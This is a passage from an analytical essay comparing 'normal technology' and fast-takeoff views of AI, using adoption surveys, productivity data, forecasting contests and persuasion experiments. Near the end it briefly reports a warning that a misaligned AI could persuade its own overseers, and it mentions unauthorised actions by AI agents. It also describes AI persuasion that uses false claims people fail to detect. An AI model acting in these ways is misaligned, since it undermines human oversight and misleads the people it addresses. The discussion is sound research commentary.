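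If the AI matched professionals, Narayanan and Kapoor could no longer cite unreliability as a reason to expect slow change, but they could still point to obstacles outside the AI. In AI as Normal Technology, they describe such capability thresholds as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. If leading models kept failing the test for several years while their benchmark scores rose, Kokotajlo and his colleagues would have to explain why AI research should be easier to automate than an ordinary office job. They might answer that AI companies can check much of their own work by computer and can tolerate many failed attempts.

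The companies already have evidence that is easier to gather. Cotra would like to know what share of a company's code changes are both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI, because a firm that stops checking this work is trusting its own product to the AI's reliability. But a company racing its competitors might stop checking too early, so this share would need to be read alongside the number of faults that reach customers.

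## How quickly working AI spreads through the economy

Even an AI that could reliably do a week's work would change little until people used it. Surveys have tracked that use for several years, but the two camps draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view that AI is spreading at record speed, and they say each side becomes more certain as evidence accumulates.

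Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose a law firm gives all 400 of its lawyers an AI drafting tool. Perhaps 180 use it, it helps with 6% of the firm's working hours, mostly for summarising emails, and the firm closes no more cases than before. Forecasters could truthfully cite this firm as evidence of fast adoption, because 100% of its lawyers have the tool, or of slow adoption, because the number of cases it closes hasn't increased.

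### People and hours

A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison because Netflix charged a subscription, Spotify at first required an invitation, and two months is too short for anyone to rearrange their work. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. By December 2024 it reportedly had over 300 million weekly users worldwide, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). Yet only 9% of American workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or video on request) every working day that autumn.

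Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated slow diffusion with the fact that hardly any ChatGPT users chose reasoning models. The example no longer holds up well, because use jumped once GPT-5 began choosing such models automatically. But the jump is weak evidence that the slower steps of diffusion have sped up, because it did not require anyone to learn a new skill or reorganise an office.

Bick and his co-authors have asked a national sample of Americans the same questions since 2024, which makes their survey a better guide. The table combines results from two Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publications, *Does generative AI save time at work?* and *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

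| Measure | Summer 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which people use it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimate | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The first row supports the fast reading and the last row supports the slow one. Hours of use grew by about half, faster than the number of users, so people who already had AI were using it more. Time saved grew more slowly than hours of use. Dividing the last row by the one above it gives about 23 minutes saved per hour of use in 2024 and 21 minutes in 2026, even though the models had improved greatly. Workers' estimates of their own time are rough, but they provide no evidence that better models made each hour of use more valuable.

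The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that Gallup also found rising use at work, while a survey by Hartley and others found a fall. It also reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it weekly, but only a quarter use it daily.

Most workers also use AI for only part of their jobs. In the second St. Louis study, nearly 14,000 workers reported which of their occupation's main tasks they performed and which of these AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who performed them. Age, education and sex explained little of the difference in AI use between workers doing similar tasks. Experience with AI mattered more. People who had used it for at least six months used it for more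 of their work. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people need time to learn what a tool is good for, and suggests that workers will keep finding more uses for AI even if the models stop improving.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

Changes in survey wording can distort long-term trends in firms' use of AI. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked American firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then began asking about use "in any business function", and the share rose to about 20% in the first months of 2026, as Garcia Luna (2026) explains in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. Most of this apparent doubling came from the new wording.

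Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that, on the old question, an employment-weighted estimate of AI use had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and it called demand "surprisingly flimsy". On the new question, use was 22% at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points since the start of the year, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026).

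Other surveys give much higher figures. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes one in which economists in four countries questioned executives at about 6,000 firms. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) covers firms in and around New York. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of small firms whose owners had attended the bank's business course. The employment-weighted Census figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which is based on a special supplement to the Census survey.

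| Who answered, and when | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| American firms, old Census question, late 2025 | About 10% |
| American firms, new Census question, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| American firms in the executives' survey, winter 2025–26 | 78% |
| American firms, new Census question, end of July 2026 | 22% |
| Service firms in the New York region, August 2026 | 61% |
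| Small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey, August 2026 | 86% |

Firm size explains part of the gap. TechInformed reconciles the Census figure of 18% with an employment-weighted estimate of 78% by noting that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of jobs. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to 78%. Most of the remaining difference must come from who answers and what the survey counts. For example, the Census Bureau asks whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks, so an owner who used a chatbot in March could truthfully answer no in May.

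Firms that report using AI often make limited use of it. In the New York region, the median service firm using AI reported that 17% of its workers used it, and the median manufacturer reported 7%. Only about 5% of service firms called AI a major strategic investment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. Even among the enthusiastic small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

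### An S-shaped curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain. In the simplest version, the odds of use (the share of firms with the technology divided by the share without it) grow by the same proportion in every period.

Suppose the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to July 2026. The odds that a firm uses AI would have risen by about 28%, from 18/82 (0.220) to 22/78 (0.282). If the odds kept rising by 28% every eight months, they would reach 1, meaning 50% of firms use AI, after about five more periods, around the end of 2029. They would reach 9, meaning 90% of firms use AI, nearly 14 periods after July 2026, in 2035.

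Firms expect use to rise by three points in the six months after July, which is consistent with the curve's projection of 25%. Such plans have been reliable before. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption by mid-2025 matched what firms had planned at the start of that year.

The later dates are much less secure, because they depend on a small difference between two survey results. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) says use hovered between 17% and 20% from December to May. Changing only the starting figure within that range gives very different dates:

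| Share at the start | Half of firms | Nine in ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | Early 2029 | Late 2033 |
| 18% | End of 2029 | 2035 |
| 20% | Mid-2033 | 2045 |

The curve also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI. In the New York survey, about half of the firms not using AI said it did not suit their kind of work. If only 60% of firms ever adopt it, use will reach 50% in the spring of 2031 and never reach 90%.

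A firm counts as a user if one employee used AI once in two weeks. The share of working hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. If it follows the same kind of curve as the share of firms, it would reach half in late 2036, about seven years after the share of firms does. The fast-takeoff view predicts that AI will become so much better that firms adopt it for different reasons, and neither curve allows for that.

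### Computers and the internet

Bick and his co-authors matched their questions about AI to those the government asked about computers in 1984, so the two technologies can be compared fairly. They count from what they consider each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022.

| Measure | Earlier technology | Generative AI |
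|---|---|---|
| Use at work | Computers: 25% after three years | 27% after two years, 45% after three and a half |
| Use outside work | Computers: 5% after three years | 34% after two years |
| Use anywhere | Internet: 20% after two years, 60% after seven | About 40% after two years, 62% after three and a half |

The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that AI had spread at work about as fast as the computer. The published version raised the estimate of overall use in late 2024 from about 40% to 45% and concluded that AI had spread faster than the computer at work, as it had overall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

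By number of users, AI has spread unusually fast. But much of its lead over personal computers comes from homes, where people already owned a phone or computer and could try a chatbot for free. An employer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, so the workers who had one probably had a good use for it. Equal rates of use therefore don't imply equal benefits. The comparison also depends on the starting date. Popular personal computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make their spread look even slower.

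The benefits of computers also took a long time to appear. A quarter of American workers used a computer in 1984, but productivity growth did not pick up until the second half of the 1990s. If AI, which 27% of workers used in 2024, followed the same path, the gains would become visible in the second half of the 2030s.

### What customers pay and what they gain

The strongest evidence that AI is spreading quickly is what customers pay for it. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, citing unnamed sources, that it had more than tripled. Todd's combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed $100 billion in July. These figures are unaudited, and annualised figures can overstate what a company will earn because they project a recent period over a whole year.

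OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled while the share of American firms using AI rose only from 18% to 22%. Some of the new money came from consumers and from abroad, but much of it probably came from existing customers paying far more. Firms rarely multiply their spending on something they find useless, so surveys that count users may be missing a rapid increase in how much a small part of the economy uses AI. Still, $100 billion in revenue is less than a thousandth of world output, and spending on AI is a cost to the customer until it produces something.

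In the survey of executives that @IT describes, 89% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity between 2023 and 2025, and 60% expected no effect over the next three years. The average American executive, however, expected a gain of 2.3% over those three years. The executives surveyed may misjudge AI's effect, since they used it for only about an hour and a half a week themselves, and 28% never used it.

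### What happens to the extra code

Programming is the easiest place to trace the effects of a productivity gain from AI, because AI is good at it and computers record each step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study by He and colleagues, follows one company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Programmers there submit their work as pull requests, bundles of changes that a colleague normally reads before the company accepts them.

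| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Requests that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to read. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than comparable ones by the same programmer. The company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers, who did not become any faster.

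This case offers some support to both camps. People were the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the company got past that bottleneck within about a year by checking less. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market pressure to make firms supervise AI carefully, whereas here it seems to have led the firm to supervise less. The early results were not disastrous, as the number of changes each developer later had to undo rose 1.4-fold, less than the 1.8-fold rise in requests per developer. But programmers only undo changes when they notice a fault, and a company that reviews less may notice fewer faults.

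AI reviewers may not solve this problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed over a thousand developers about their workload and found no sign that those who used AI to review code avoided the difficulties caused by the extra code. This doesn't show that AI reviewers are useless, because the most overloaded teams may be the most likely to use them.

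Even when a company accepts code, people may not use the resulting software. Some of the code may improve existing programs, but some may go into features that nobody wants. People also have limited time to try new software, and better AI programmers will not increase that time.

### Jobs and national productivity

Firms report few job losses from AI so far. Garcia Luna found that about 96% of American firms using AI had seen no change in headcount over six months, and that the rest were evenly split between adding and cutting staff. In the New York region, 4% of service firms had laid people off because of AI, compared with 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13% had hired more.

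Several economists think some firms have stopped hiring beginners, a change that layoff counts would not show. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* reviews related studies. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed.

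Two other studies cast doubt on whether AI is the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged the use of AI. If AI were the cause, the pattern should have been stronger at those firms, unless employees elsewhere were using AI without encouragement. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes this too, but reports in its review that the original pattern remains after accounting for remote work and interest rates, and after excluding the technology industry. An effect of AI on beginners is plausible, but economists have not yet separated it from the other changes in office work since the pandemic.

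National productivity figures show no boom. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated, before official figures came out, that American productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below its long-run average of 2%. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas reviews experiments in which AI improved performance on individual tasks, sometimes by more than 50%, but finds no convincing sign of these gains in the national figures.

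If the survey of working hours is right, AI's effect on productivity growth probably wouldn't be clearly visible yet. The share of working time that workers say AI saves them rose by 0.6 percentage points in nearly two years. Even if they turned all of that time into output, it would add only about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. The same survey also makes Acemoglu's forecast look low. Bick and his co-authors calculated that the time savings of late 2024 could already raise productivity by 1.1%, more than Acemoglu expected in a decade. However, workers may have overestimated the time they saved, or spent some of it on longer breaks.

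### Could the pace change after strong AGI?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues can accept nearly all these figures because they expect fast adoption only once AI can do much of the adapting itself. That means no adoption figure from before strong AGI could count against their view, so it helps to look for places where faster adoption should appear early.

One early sign of rapid spread would be faster adoption as models improve. Between the start of 2025 and spring 2026, the best AI's 50% time horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time) grew from under an hour to at least 16 hours. Over the same period, the share of workers using AI rose by about two or three percentage points every quarter, with no lasting acceleration (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). This is modest evidence that the number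 of users depends little on how capable AI is. Revenue did accelerate, though, so better models may first lead a few industries to use AI more.

Software should provide the earliest test, because it is lightly regulated and AI is closer to professional standards there than in most fields. If AI starts to handle the steps after writing code, such as reviewing it, testing it and working out what customers want, companies should release much more software that people use, not just write more code. If AI matches professional programmers and companies still aren't releasing much more of this software several years later, the fast-takeoff view will have failed in the industry where it was most likely to hold.

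Medical offices would test the opposite case. Economists predicted from medical secretaries' tasks that 61% of them would use AI, but the St. Louis researchers found that only 17% did. The researchers suggest privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes as likely reasons for such gaps. If use rose towards 61% as models improved while the rules stayed the same, much of the obstacle was the AI's unreliability. If use stayed low while other office workers used AI more, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good evidence that the obstacle lay outside the AI. Comparing new firms with older rivals in lightly regulated industries such as advertising would also be useful.

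For the whole economy, both camps could forecast whether generative AI will assist at least a quarter of American working hours by the end of 2028. The S-shaped curve through the survey results projects only about 12% of hours by then, so a quarter would be a clear break from the trend. The survey asks people about their own work, so it would miss work that AI did entirely by itself. The forecasters would therefore also need to predict output per hour worked, which would rise sharply if AI did a lot of useful work on its own.

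## How far AI can exceed trained humans

AI's effect once people use it depends partly on how much better than people it can become. People who expect a fast takeoff think superintelligence will plan, invent and negotiate far better than anyone alive, and so get around the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can outperform trained people by that much in the tasks that confer power. If a general's staff can already predict almost everything predictable about a campaign, a much more intelligent machine could predict only a little more.

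Persuasion affects AI adoption. Alexander expects superintelligence to persuade officials to cut red tape, but an AI that argued no better than a good lobbyist would presumably have about as much success with each official. It would still be cheaper and could approach thousands of officials at once, so a limit on persuasive skill would weaken the fast-takeoff view without refuting it.

### Why people might be near the limit

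Narayanan and Kapoor count tools and training as part of human ability, so a team's skill at forecasting an election includes its polls, its statistics and decades of research on which methods work. They also think some error is "irreducible" because events are partly random, and that in many fields trained people are already close to this minimum. Speed gives computers a decisive advantage in chess, but AI as Normal Technology argues that the calculations behind a forecast are fairly simple, so a trained team with ordinary software can make nearly all the possible improvements.

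The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 | (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 |
| 60% | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 |

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an event is 70% likely given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and average 0.21 on events like this. A forecaster who said 60% would average 0.22, and it would take more than 300 such questions to be fairly sure the first was better rather than luckier. If human teams are usually within ten percentage points of the best possible forecast, even a superintelligence could beat them only slightly.

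However, the limit depends on what forecasters can find out. If better information showed that half of those events were 90% likely and the other half 50% likely, the best possible average would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that irreducible error is not a fixed number, and say that better polling reduces it. The disagreement is about whether AI could find useful information that a trained team with simple tools would miss.

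Alexander sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. He argues that evolution never selected people for good Brier scores. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, he also points out that exceptional people keep surpassing what everyone took for the maximum. A writer in 1980 would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits, one in 2010 at individual superforecasters, and one in 2020 at teams of superforecasters. But Alexander grants that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that the room for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much".

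*AI is not normal technology*, a critique from May 2026, adds protein structure prediction as an example of a task where human progress had stalled below the natural limit. By its account, accuracy had stuck at about 40% before the AI program AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI's recent results in mathematics may be another example. The critique also objects that if AI counts as one of people's tools, it can never outperform people, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in human ability. This matters in cases like chess, where a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone for years after computers beat the world champion, but has added nothing since about 2013.

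The objection fits Narayanan and Kapoor's general view of human ability better than it fits their predictions, which mention only "simple automated tools". A program that reads hundreds of documents and writes its own forecast isn't a simple tool in any ordinary sense.

### Forecasting world events

Their first prediction is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They were thinking particularly of teams, and above all of teams with those simple tools.

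Specialists had good reasons to expect the same. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, call the subject "algorithm-unfriendly" because the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable. Professional forecasters also beat AI in four successive quarterly contests on Metaculus from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and *AI forecasting in 2026* shows that their lead was largest in the last one. When Metaculus (2026) launched a new comparison in February, it projected that AI would not overtake its professionals until about mid-2027.

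AI seems to have caught up sooner. ForecastBench asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet and compares their forecasts with superforecasters'. Some questions are based on data such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which call for more judgement.

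"Indistinguishable" is a weak claim because a test can miss a small difference, as the 300-question example suggests. The Institute also had to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on the newer questions, because they made their predictions in 2024.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the people in this comparison worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point is good and directly relevant to a prediction that mentions teams.

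Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they are shown. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. After allowing for the number of comparisons, it found none that clearly beat the price it had been given. A market price combines the views of many people with money at stake, so this result fits the idea that a well-informed crowd is already close to the limit. The result is weaker evidence for that idea now that AI systems trade on the same markets and help to set the prices.

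On September 5th an AI finished first in the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, competing against people who were free to update their forecasts. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

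The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and few of the reported questions were about geopolitics. The scoring rewarded whoever stayed closest to the right answer for longest, which should help a program that can check the news at any hour. The forecasts also looked only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The forecaster has nevertheless changed his mind since writing a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people.

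His explanation is that AI still has worse judgement than people, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when proper research would take too long. AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If he is right, forecasting resembles chess more than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, because AI is fast enough to use information that a human team would never get round to reading.

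On this evidence, AI has roughly matched good individual forecasters on questions that resolve within months. That isn't "meaningfully" outperforming a trained team, so the prediction has held so far, and the May 2026 critique was premature in calling it "already being falsified". But AI went from clearly losing to rough parity in about a year. If trained people are near the limit, AI's scores should level off close to theirs over the next few generations of models. If the scores keep improving on the same kinds of question, Alexander will have been right about the limit.

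Better tests of AI against trained forecasters are possible. The Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, though Good Judgment says it will repeat an earlier mistake unless forecasters can talk to one another and update their predictions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and three AI companies. The most informative test would compare AI alone, teams with ordinary software, and teams that also have the AI on the same political questions over a year or more. If the teams with the AI did no better than the AI alone, people would no longer be adding anything, as in chess.

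None of this would show that AI can use its foresight to gain power. A government choosing a policy needs to know what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that specialists still thought it worse at them than top superforecasters. But AI doesn't have to be more accurate to matter. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. People could now get forecasts for many decisions that nobody would have paid to forecast before.

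### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiments so far on something close to this, with an analysis of nearly 19,000 written conversations with about 6,900 people.

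In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, without being told which it was, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

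| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The experts had a strong incentive to try hard, with prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching brought no statistically clear improvement. None of the 275 people had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

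AI was much more persuasive than world-class debaters, mainly because it could write so much. It produced 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters did only about a point better than the winners of a tournament for ordinary people, and coaching hardly helped them, because they were near the limit of what one person can type rather than of how far a conversation can change someone's mind.

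Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the experiment did not test their prediction, which favours teams with simple tools. Each persuader worked alone and could neither paste in prepared text nor type while waiting for a reply. Between five and six debaters writing at once would match the AI's output if they could avoid repeating one another, and one debater with a file of prepared paragraphs might do nearly as well. The prediction about skill could therefore still hold, but few campaigns could afford six debaters for every voter.

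They could also say that changing someone's opinion about a policy is different from getting them to harm themselves. The fourth experiment came somewhat closer to testing the latter, because it involved real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Donors do lose money, but many are glad to give it, and giving an extra 21 pence is very different from signing away a house.

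Alexander's side can answer that the participants were poor at noticing when they were being misled. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. Someone who can't tell good information from bad is presumably easier to lead into a bad decision. This evidence makes the prediction look doubtful, but it is indirect. The May 2026 critique also cites suicides linked to chatbots, which are alarming but don't show whether AI is more persuasive than a human manipulator would have been.

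Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Fading matters little if the aim is to get a single signature or bank transfer, but much more if it is to change a country's public opinion about allowing AI in courts and hospitals. An AI might sustain its effect by talking to the same people repeatedly, but the experiments did not test this.

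Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI with the wrong goals could sway the people assigned to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such checks when they say that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 also cast doubt on that claim.

To test Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction directly, researchers would need to give people something to lose without doing them real harm. They could pay participants for each correct answer in a quiz, warn them that their partner might be trying to mislead them, and have either an AI or a trained team with prepared material argue for wrong answers. If the AI cost participants much more money than the team did, the prediction would have failed. If both failed to mislead participants about equally often, people's wariness of being cheated would limit what better persuasion can achieve.
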